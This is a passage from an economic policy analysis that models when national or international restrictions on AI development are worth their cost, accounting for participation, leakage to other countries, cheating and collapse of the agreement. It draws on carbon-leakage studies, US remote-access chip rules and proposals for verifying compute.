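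Leakage still makes the agreement less useful. At a 2% chance of catastrophe, it cuts the world's net gain from $48 trillion to $19.2 trillion. It also gives outsiders another reason not to join, since they gain business as well as free protection.

The cancellation is only approximate in practice. Work that moves because of a restriction usually goes somewhere less suitable, since otherwise it would have been there already. If relocated work delivered 80% of its former benefit and kept all of its danger, the world's threshold at λ = 0.6 would be 0.65%. A change in danger matters more, as shown in the table, which assumes that s is 0.5 and that relocated work is as productive as before.

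| Leakage rate λ | Relocation danger ω | Risk factor R | Threshold, one country's account | Threshold, world account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.4% | 0.29% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.04 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

If the work becomes safer when it relocates, leakage lowers the world's threshold below 0.5%. Leakage leaves a government that cares only about its own residents worse off, unless they get enough of the benefit back through imports.

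### How much carbon leaks

Climate policy is the best source of evidence on the size of λ, because economists have studied it for decades. Some simulate a policy in a model of world trade before it starts, others look for its effects in the data afterwards, and the two methods have produced different answers.

Branger and Quirion's 25 studies, from 2004 to 2012, are all simulations and contain 310 estimates of leakage. Leakage is typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. The mean falls to 6% if governments also charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. No estimate comes near 100%, but Branger and Quirion point out that leakage could in theory exceed 100% if production outside the regulated countries were dirtier, which is the climate equivalent of λω rising above 1.

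*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a newer review by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), covers schemes that make companies hold permits for their emissions. Its 25 comparable modelling studies estimate leakage rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means outsiders cut their emissions too, for example because clean technology spread to them.

At s = 0.5 and ω = 1, a leakage rate of 14% raises the member country's threshold from 1% to 1.16%, and a rate of 27% raises it to 1.4%. Leakage at the average rate is therefore a minor problem for the example's restriction compared with low participation. But the averages depend on the choice of models. In Chen and colleagues' sample, models of the whole economy give leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models, while Branger and Quirion found that whole-economy models give higher rates.

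After-the-fact studies give more mixed results. Branger and Quirion reported in 2013 that such studies had found no evidence of leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled only the studies without a substantial risk of bias and found no statistically significant effect on international trade or on emissions that companies shift to their own subsidiaries. They did find a significant effect on investment. French and German companies, and companies under China's pilot schemes, invested more outside the schemes. In the United States, power plants outside the regulated states burned slightly more coal. These studies measure changes in trade, investment or power generation, so their results can't be used as values of λ in the formula.

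Part of the difference comes from the policies. Most of the trade studies cover the early years of the European scheme, when governments gave vulnerable industries many free permits, so companies had little reason to leave. The methods also differ. Researchers who follow individual companies can't observe effects that run through the whole economy, such as a fall in world fuel prices when Europe burns less. Modellers can include those effects, but they often assume that capital can't move between countries, which rules out investment leakage, the kind with the strongest evidence from real schemes. The models may therefore overstate leakage through trade and understate leakage through new factories.

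Both routes have counterparts in AI. If members of an agreement buy fewer chips, chips become cheaper and easier for everyone else to get, unless members also limit exports. Companies can also build new data centres wherever the rules are loosest. Rented computing power is most like electricity, since both reach the customer through a cable. Modelling studies of American electricity schemes estimated leakage at 42% and 45%, and according to one of them, the total could exceed 100% if it included increased coal exports and greater gas production worldwide.

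The carbon evidence doesn't support the idea that a severe restriction leaks at a higher rate than a mild one. Chen and colleagues found that the carbon price had almost no effect on the leakage rate in models, and investment moved away from China's pilot schemes at an average price of only $5 per ton. A stricter policy raises emissions more outside the region but also cuts them more inside it, so the leakage rate can rise or fall. In one model that Branger and Quirion cite, leakage fell from 32% to 27% as Europe's cut deepened from 10% to 30%, and in another it rose from 15% to 21%.

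Larger agreements leak less because the work has fewer places to move to. Branger and Quirion's statistical model predicts a carbon leakage rate of 17% if only Europe takes part, covering 15% of world emissions, and 10% if the group covers 71%. If leakage from an AI agreement followed the same pattern, this growth in membership would lower the threshold for one country from 4.0% to 0.78%. Most of the fall comes from wider participation, since the thresholds without leakage would be 3.3% and 0.70%.

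Chen and colleagues find a stronger effect, with leakage falling by 4.7 points for every ten points of extra coverage. Who joins also matters. In one model they cite, leakage through trade falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European effort. The equivalent for AI would be to bring in the countries best placed to host other countries' data centres.

### Computing power rented abroad

The evidence on AI consists of laws, investigations and models. None of it measures a leakage rate, but it does show which routes matter. The clearest route is remote rental, which the United States moved to close in November 2026.

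Since 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has limited exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. These companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries that had the chips they were not allowed to import. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents its new rule as a way to stop this workaround.

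The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in online shops, are exempt.

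Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on their published speed. The limit applies to a single data centre or several that work as one.

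ω is probably close to 1, because the same developer does the work before and after it moves, and the developer's location doesn't change its security or safety practices. The outcome therefore depends mainly on λ, which the agency hasn't estimated. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that the agency put no figure on the amount of computing involved. The rule is evidence that officials considered the gap worth closing, but it doesn't show how wide the gap was.

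A country that limited its own AI companies would face the same problem. If the limit applied to data centres on its territory, a company could continue by renting capacity abroad. The American rule avoids this by basing the restriction on where the customer and its parent company are headquartered, wherever the chips are. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporters report the shipments.

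A customer could still divide its work among unlinked data centres and stay below the threshold at each. This would be awkward for a large training run, which needs many chips to exchange data constantly, but much easier for running finished models.

### Capabilities copied from leading models

A developer with too few chips can also save computing power through distillation, in which it trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. This takes far less work than discovering the same abilities from scratch. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees' chairmen write that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The chairmen conclude that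 much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities obtained in this way.

Distillation raises the leakage rate of a limit on computing power, because it gives developers a substitute for chips. But if a limit on the leading models stopped American companies from training stronger ones, others would have nothing stronger to copy, and leakage through distillation could be negative, as it is when clean technology spreads. This effect is separate from how fast a follower catches up with a leader that has paused.

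Copying may also raise ω. According to the committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged, five months earlier, too dangerous for general release. Zhipu had published its model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and modify it. Removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

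Suppose, for illustration, that a country restricted the release of its own well-guarded models, that 30% of the restricted use moved to models like this one, and that each unit of use that moved became four times as dangerous. Then λω would be 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the restriction would increase the risk of misuse. If leakage were 14%, as in the average carbon model, λω would be 0.56, and the restriction would keep 44% of its protective effect.

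The committees have a position to defend, since their recommendations include building an American alternative to Chinese open models. Their strongest example concerns cyberattacks and provides little evidence about whether relocated work makes people more likely to lose control of an AI system, the other main route to catastrophe. The comparison with Mythos Preview measures what two models can do, but nobody has measured how many people would switch from one to the other because of a restriction.

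### Falling costs

Leakage can grow even if members never change their policy. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models a government that tries to keep a dangerous AI capability away from people it doesn't trust. Each potential user weighs what the capability is worth to them against the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more people find the capability worth acquiring, and the government has to police all of them. If this takes more enforcement than the government can sustain, the controls fail.

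In this model, export controls and similar measures raise the cost of the capability, which deters people who were only just willing to acquire it and gives a limited period of protection. The government can extend that period by investing in forms of enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of people to monitor rises. Sytsma recommends using the time to protect the other inputs an attacker needs to cause harm with the capability, because they may stay scarce after the AI itself is easy to get. The model is stylised and doesn't estimate how long the period would last for any real capability.

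Rising leakage raises the threshold. Suppose that the half-sized agreement in the example starts with no leakage, that λ rises steadily to 0.9 over ten years, and that ω is 1. Leakage then averages 0.45 over the decade, which gives a threshold of about 1.8%. Assuming that leakage stays at zero would give 1%.

At a 2% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the decade, the restriction is worth its cost in the first year but not in the last. Each year costs a resident $2,000 and prevents an expected loss of $4,000 × (1 − λ). The two are equal when λ reaches 0.5, after about five and a half years. Ending the restriction then would leave each resident about $5,600 better off on average, compared with $2,000 if it ran for the full decade. The rate at which leakage rises is an assumption here, but stopping early is better at any rate that takes leakage past the tolerable level before the decade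 ends.

### Movement inside one company

Leakage can also occur without anything crossing a border. If a rule covers one stage of AI development, a company can move its staff and computers to another stage.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published proposals for slowing AI development. The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects of several measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). One was a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, while the company's other research continued. The group estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

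Six weeks is 42 days, so 93–95% of the delay does not carry over to the outcome that matters. If that were the leakage rate and members still bore the full cost, the threshold for one country at s = 0.5 would be between 14% and 21%. But members would not bear the full cost, because the company goes on doing useful research in the meantime, and if AI's dangers arrive two or three days late, its benefits probably do too. K falls along with R, as it does on the world account. A six-week delay of this kind has a small cost and a tiny effect, and its threshold could be much the same as that of a longer one.

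A different restriction leaves companies fewer ways to compensate. Amodei proposes that they wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly better model before using it to improve future models, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland reports the effect on two milestones, an AI that can fully automate AI research and one that can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

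| Waiting period, applied throughout | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not given |

The waits apply to each new model in turn, so they delay later milestones by more than the length of one wait. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind the one they are waiting for. This shift of work from the newest model to the previous one is also a form of leakage.

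All of these delays are modelled, and the two analyses share a model, so their broad agreement doesn't confirm either one. Lifland describes his estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait as medians of wide distributions. They also assume, generously, that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The baseline is uncertain as well. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, forecasts that AI will probably be able to take over AI research at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, but warns that the modelling may contain errors. On that forecast, a two-month delay is a noticeable fraction of the time left, but far short of the ten years of protection in the example.

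Limits based on a single measurement can leak in a similar way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree not to push perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, below certain limits until they can better understand and monitor AI. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. He acknowledges that such limits miss advances made after pretraining, when companies teach models to reason and use tools. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover add that companies could game the measure. They think the proposal would help, but less than other ways of slowing down.

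Lifland's group prefers to cap the total computing power that companies use for AI research. Under such a cap, a company would gain much less by switching from pretraining to another kind of experiment, because both would count toward the same limit. It could still rent machines abroad or copy from a rival. It could also hide some of its work, but that is cheating rather than leakage.

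## How the odds of cheating change the threshold

If other members discover the cheating, or the cheater stops hiding it, the agreement may collapse and everyone returns to unrestricted development. If nobody finds out, the agreement survives, and the other members keep giving up the benefits of unrestricted development while the cheater ignores the restriction. The defection probability, d, measures only the chance of collapse. Secret work under a surviving agreement acts more like leakage.

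### When cheating ends the agreement

An agreement that collapses has still cost its members something and may still have protected them for a while. Let τ be the fraction of the full cost that members have paid by the time of the collapse, and let β be the fraction of the agreement's protective effect that they keep. If a ten-year agreement in the running example collapses after five years, each resident has given up $10,000 of the $20,000, so τ is 0.5. If a catastrophe is equally likely in every year, five years of protection is worth half as much as ten, so β is also 0.5.

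With probability 1 − d the agreement runs its course, and members pay the whole cost and get the whole effect. With probability d they pay τ of the cost and get β of the effect. On average:

K = (1 − d) + d × τ

R = (1 − d) + d × β

These formulas describe a universal agreement without leakage. In other cases R also includes the factor s × (1 − λω), so the threshold for one country is:

P* = P0 × [(1 − d) + dτ] / [s × (1 − λω) × ((1 − d) + dβ)]

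If τ and β are equal, K and R are equal too, and the chance of collapse doesn't change the threshold. An agreement that collapses halfway gives members half of the protection at half of the cost. The risk of collapse still makes the agreement worth less to them. At a 2% chance of catastrophe, a universal agreement that is sure to last is worth $60,000 to each resident, while one with a 30% chance of collapsing halfway is worth $51,000 on average.

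Cheating raises the threshold when the agreement collapses after members have borne a larger share of its costs than they have received of its benefits. The danger may come late in the term, so that a collapse after five years removes protection just before people need it. The cheater may have resumed dangerous work long before anyone noticed. Some costs, such as setting up inspections, fall at the start. If members have borne half of the cost at collapse and received no benefit (β = 0), a 30% chance of collapse makes K 0.85 and R 0.7. The threshold then rises by a factor of 1.21, from 0.5% to 0.61%.

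The reverse is possible too. Safety research done during the agreement could keep protecting people after it ends, or the early years could be the most dangerous. If β were 0.8, the same 30% chance of collapse would lower the threshold to 0.45%.

Low participation and leakage barely change the world's threshold, because outsiders keep or gain much of what members give up. But if the agreement collapses after everyone has paid for five years and the protection turns out to be worthless, nobody else has gained the money, so the factor of 1.21 applies to the world's threshold as well.

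### When collapse leaves the world worse off

β can also be negative. The full agreement in the example removes 40% of the risk, so a β of −0.5 means that collapse leaves the risk 20% higher than if nobody had signed anything. A 2% chance of catastrophe would become 2.4%. With a 30% chance of collapse halfway through, R falls to 0.55 and the threshold rises by a factor of 1.55, to 0.77%.

If collapse is likely enough, the expected harm cancels the expected protection. R reaches zero when (1 − d) + dβ = 0, which gives a critical value of:

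d = 1 / (1 − β)

The critical value is 67% for a β of −0.5 and 50% for a β of −1. At or above it, no probability of catastrophe justifies the agreement. The table shows the thresholds for a universal agreement that would collapse halfway through.

| Chance of collapse d | Protection lost (β = 0) | Risk 20% higher than with no agreement (β = −0.5) | Risk 40% higher than with no agreement (β = −1) |
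|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53% | 0.56% | 0.59% |
| 30% | 0.61% | 0.77% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.75% | 1.5% | Never worthwhile |
| 70% | 1.1% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

The best-developed argument that β could be negative concerns Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China. It appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to stop racing, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Computing power keeps growing while the deal holds back software improvements.

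Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the computing power that accumulates during a deal to fuel. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would run about 25 times as fast as it would have without a deal. In 2040 it would run about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could be over in a day.

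*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses while its computing power keeps growing, then passes through each later stage of capability faster than if it had developed at full speed throughout. If the catastrophe hazard is proportional to speed, the risk of each stage stays the same, because doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves the time spent in the stage. If the hazard rises more than proportionally, catching up quickly adds risk.

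Small departures from proportionality between hazard and speed matter at these speeds. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard grows with speed to the power 1.05 and that all of the risk comes from the explosion. Running the explosion 25 times faster then raises the risk by 17% and makes β about −0.4 in the example, while running it 600 times faster raises the risk by 38% and makes β about −0.9. If the power were 1.2, a collapse in 2033 would almost double the risk and β would be about −2.3. The agreement would then not be worth signing at any level of risk if its chance of collapse were above 31%. Nobody has measured this exponent.

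The accumulated computing power would also speed up AI's benefits after a collapse, so members might recover some of what they gave up, which would lower τ and partly offset the damage. Plan A addresses the problem through what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each side could destroy the other's newest data centres if the deal failed, leaving less computing power to use. An agreement could also avoid most of the problem by limiting the growth of computing power itself.

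### How likely a collapse is

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives Plan A about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the chance is the same each year, it is about 6.3% a year, and a collapse within the ten years would come after 4.5 years on average, so τ would be about 0.45. In the example, when d is 48%, the threshold is 0.71% if the protection is lost and 1.3% if β is −0.5. The agreement would never be worthwhile if collapse left the risk more than about 43% higher than it would have been with no agreement.

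The 48% probably overstates d, since an impaired agreement may still do some good and cheating is only one cause of failure. Friedman argues that the plan's technical detail hides the harder problem of getting governments to want it. The plan's own estimate of the chance that it will happen is only 3% to 15%, but that figure does not affect the threshold, which applies to a government deciding whether to sign.

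Arms control agreements can break down through open exit as well as secret cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post whose author contributed to the scenario, notes that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Russia suspended its participation openly, and the United States walked out of the Iran deal. Neither arrangement ended because inspectors caught a secret violation. An open exit has the same effect on K and R as discovered cheating, so an estimate of d that covers only secret violations would be too low.

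The danger from a collapse can also grow as an agreement ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a mutual pause in which the weaker side starts six months behind. That side would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after both sides have complied for two years, which leaves the other side less time to notice and respond. The result hardly changes if the move from today's AI to much stronger systems takes 36 months instead of 18.

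A late collapse therefore combines a high τ with a low β. If a ten-year agreement had a 30% chance of collapsing after nine years, and the collapse left β at −0.9, K would be 0.97, R 0.43 and the threshold 1.1%. That is more than double the threshold for an agreement certain to last. Short agreements with a planned end avoid some of this danger.

### More members, more possible cheaters

Wider participation lowers the threshold by covering more of the dangerous activity, but each additional member could also cheat. Suppose each member able to bring down the agreement has an independent 5% chance of doing so before the term ends. The chance that at least one of n such members does so is d = 1 − 0.95^n. To isolate the effect of d, the table assumes universal coverage and that any collapse happens halfway through the term.

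| Capable members | Chance that none cheats | d | Threshold, β = 0 | Threshold, β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 0.67% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 21% | 79% | 1.4% | Never worthwhile |

A member that brings little activity into the agreement may not be worth the extra risk. Raising s from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers one country's threshold by about 1%. If the new member also adds a 5% chance of collapse to an otherwise secure agreement, the threshold rises by about 2.6% with β at zero, so the net effect is harmful. Negotiators can avoid this by writing the treaty so that a small member's violation triggers penalties but leaves the other members' commitments in place.

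The calculation should include only members capable of seriously dangerous work. Astral Codex Ten argues that no country besides the United States and China could do much with AI on its own, which would put the number at two for now. The number grows as dangerous capabilities become cheaper, as in Sytsma's model of counterproliferation.

The 5% also has to be each member's chance of cheating over the whole term. If each member had a 5% chance of cheating in any given year, two members would have only a 36% chance of completing ten years without a violation.

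Members probably do not decide independently whether to cheat, because they respond to the same events. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis, such as a war or a breakthrough that makes cheating much more rewarding, and that each member has a 50% chance of cheating in a crisis and never cheats otherwise. Each member's overall chance of cheating is still 5%, but the chance that none cheats is 92.5% with two members and about 90% with ten or thirty. The number of members hardly matters because the agreement usually fails in a crisis and otherwise survives.

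By contrast, differences between members slightly lower the chance of full compliance for a given average chance of cheating. If nine members each had a 1% chance of cheating and the tenth had a 41% chance, the average would still be 5%, but the chance of full compliance would be 54% instead of 60%. The temptation to cheat also depends on what the other members do, so the 5% would change as countries joined or left.

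### How much work could go on in secret

Analysts estimate secret work mostly by counting chips, since large-scale AI development needs many of them. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two governments would send inspectors and require that new chips go only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and the governments would trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project expects this to locate about 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries would then move the chips they found into licensed data centres, where each could inspect the other's work.

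In its supplement on covert projects, the authors estimate that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. They assume that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China runs a competent programme to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. In the scenario itself, China hides the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips out of 200 million, or 0.25%.

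The authors say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. They list covert projects among the topics that most need further research. The estimate is also a judgement of how well two governments would perform a task neither has attempted.

The model may be too generous in assuming that a cheating government would start its secret programme a year before signing. Ilie (2026), in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, an article for the Romanian news site HotNews, relays a report that China's spy agency has for years run a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. The campaign is aimed at American export controls and violates no AI agreement, but a government that already has such a programme might have more to hide than the model allows.

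Public records of today's chips look much less complete than the records Plan A would need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million (22%), about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the 4.5 million could be traced with more work, leaving around a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

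The 5% and the 1.4% are compatible. An outside group using public information found the owners of 78% of chips, whereas governments could demand sales records and send inspectors. A chip without a known owner may also be in an ordinary company's server room. However, knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites.

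Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend concentrating on chips, because the supply chain is narrow and secret data centres may be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion after dividing enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing undeclared chips. The first two tasks remain feasible even when a small number of chips is enough to be dangerous, because inspectors already know where the chips involved are. Finding undeclared chips becomes much harder.

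Satellites can usually find a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts, or anything larger. Detection is much less reliable below that size, and satellites cannot completely rule out a deliberately hidden government facility even at the equivalent of 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure comes from one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

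### Whether a small hidden project could become dangerous

If risk is proportional to activity, secret work on this scale hardly affects the threshold and can be added to leakage. If 1.4% of the restricted activity continues in secret and is as dangerous as before, R is 0.986 and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.507%. A secret project might be more dangerous per chip because no outsider checks its work. Even if it were ten times as dangerous, the threshold would be 0.58%.

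The result changes if any one project could cause the catastrophe. What matters then is whether the hidden project can reach the dangerous capability before the agreement ends. A project with little computing power can make up for it with better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the hidden project has 1/g of the computing power it needs, and algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, the wait in years is:

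ln(g) / ln(a)

The table applies this formula at the historical rate and at a much slower, illustrative rate of a factor of 1.5 a year. It shows when a hidden project could match what the larger amount of computing power could have done at the start of the agreement.

| Hidden project | Factor to make up | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the world's AI computing power | 20 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
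| One thirtieth of what a leading company had | 30 | 3.1 | 8.4 |
| 1.4% of the world's AI computing power | 71 | 3.9 | 10.5 |
| 0.1% of the world's AI computing power | 1,000 | 6.3 | 17.0 |

The row for one thirtieth comes from *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, an online discussion in which a defender of the plan says a secret project could have at most one thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. If the dangerous capability needed ten times as much computation as anything available at the start, every wait would be 2.1 years longer at the fast rate and 5.7 years longer at the slow one. Chips also wear out, and a hidden project might struggle to replace them.

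The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Some readers objected that a Chinese project would then take over ten years to do what unrestricted companies would have done in about one. The AI Futures Project replies that computing power drives progress and the hidden project would have very little. This answer also depends on algorithms improving slowly, as the table's last two columns show. Plan A makes AI research public, so a hidden project could copy any improvement that legal researchers discovered. The AI Futures Project therefore wants most legal progress to come from more computing power, which a hidden project can't copy. That growth in computing power would also make a collapse more dangerous, so guarding against secret cheating in this way lowers β.

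Restricting the research as well would avoid that trade-off, but it is difficult to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and testing them takes far more chips, which makes the work easier to notice. Scher also speculates that making such research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, which would make the slower rates in the table more plausible. A sudden breakthrough would be more worrying than the steady trend, since it could make a small project dangerous with little warning.

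The threshold depends on these waiting times. Suppose the hidden project recreates the whole risk as soon as it becomes dangerous, and other members keep paying because they don't know about it. If the project has 1.4% of the world's computing power and progress continues at the historical rate, protection lasts 3.9 years out of ten, so R is 0.39 and the threshold is 1.3%. If there is only a 30% chance that such a project exists, R is 0.82 and the threshold is 0.61%. At the slower rate of progress, the project would not become dangerous within ten years and the threshold would stay at 0.5%. The size of the hidden share therefore matters less than the speed of algorithmic progress, which nobody can forecast with confidence.

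### Layers of verification

No single method would catch every violation, so most proposals combine several. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers, based on published research and 18 interviews with experts:

- security features built into AI chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
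- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The layers were designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The technical layers offer the clearest evidence, but they are probably easy to get around until engineers have done much more research and testing. Governments could start using the three layers that rely on people almost immediately, though their effectiveness depends on how loyal a cheater's staff are. Scher and Thiergart find that most technical methods need years of development, and suggest that inspectors with physical access could often substitute for them until then.

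Adding layers of detection reduces the chance that a hidden project goes unnoticed. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of detecting the project, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.5^6, or 1.6%. With only the three layers that rely on people, it would be 12.5%. These figures are illustrative, and independence is again doubtful because a government that controls access to its data centres and intimidates potential whistleblowers weakens several layers at once.

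More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer had a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm across six layers would be 26%. An agreement that collapsed at every alarm would have a d of at least 26% even if nobody cheated. If members acted only when at least two layers indicated a violation, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 3%, and they would still catch 89% of real violations.

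The detection methods that governments could use first may also be the first to weaken. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect secret projects, partly because frontier AI research depends on perhaps tens of thousands of people with rare skills. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a hidden project will need computing power but few people, so there will be fewer employees to interview or to report it.

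## The threshold from one country acting alone to near-universal agreement

A government weighing a restriction on AI development has to allow for low participation, relocation and cheating all at once. For a country that counts only its own costs and losses, the corrections multiply:

K = (1 − d) + d × τ

R = s × (1 − λω) × [(1 − d) + d × β]

P* = P0 × K / R

Here s is participation, λ is leakage, ω is the relative danger of relocated work, and d is the chance that the agreement collapses. If it does, members have borne a fraction τ of the cost and keep a fraction β of the protection.

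The table applies the formula to seven arrangements, using illustrative inputs. Unless a row gives other values, the base threshold P0 is 0.5%, relocated work is as dangerous as before (ω = 1), and a collapse comes after members have paid half the cost and leaves them no protection (τ = 0.5, β = 0). The last column shows the average gain or loss per resident of a member country if the chance of catastrophe is 2%.

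| Arrangement | s | λ | d | K | R | Threshold P* | Net result at a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country alone | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5% | −$4,000 |
| One country alone, heavy leakage | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 10% | −$16,000 |
| One country with allies | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 1.2% | +$12,400 |
| Two leading powers | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.74% | +$31,000 |
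| Near-universal and verified | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.56% | +$49,400 |
| Fragile two-power deal (β = −0.5) | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 1.3% | +$8,500 |
| One country alone, relocated work more dangerous (ω = 1.8) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | −0.04 | None exists | −$23,200 |

In the first row, the country does half of the world's dangerous work, and 60% of what it stops moves elsewhere. Stopping therefore has 0.5 × 0.4, or a fifth, of the full effect and cuts the risk by 8% instead of 40%. The full effect is worth $4 million × P to each resident, so a fifth of it is worth $800,000 × P. That equals the $20,000 cost when P is 2.5%.

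An agreement between the two leading powers starts with 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 of the full effect. A 20% chance of collapse reduces this to 0.612, which is worth $2,448,000 × P. The average cost is 80% of $20,000 plus 20% of $10,000, or $18,000, so the break-even probability is $18,000 / $2,448,000, or 0.74%. In the fragile version, collapse is twice as likely and leaves the risk about 15% higher than it would have been with no agreement. This halves the protection but only lowers the average cost to $16,000.

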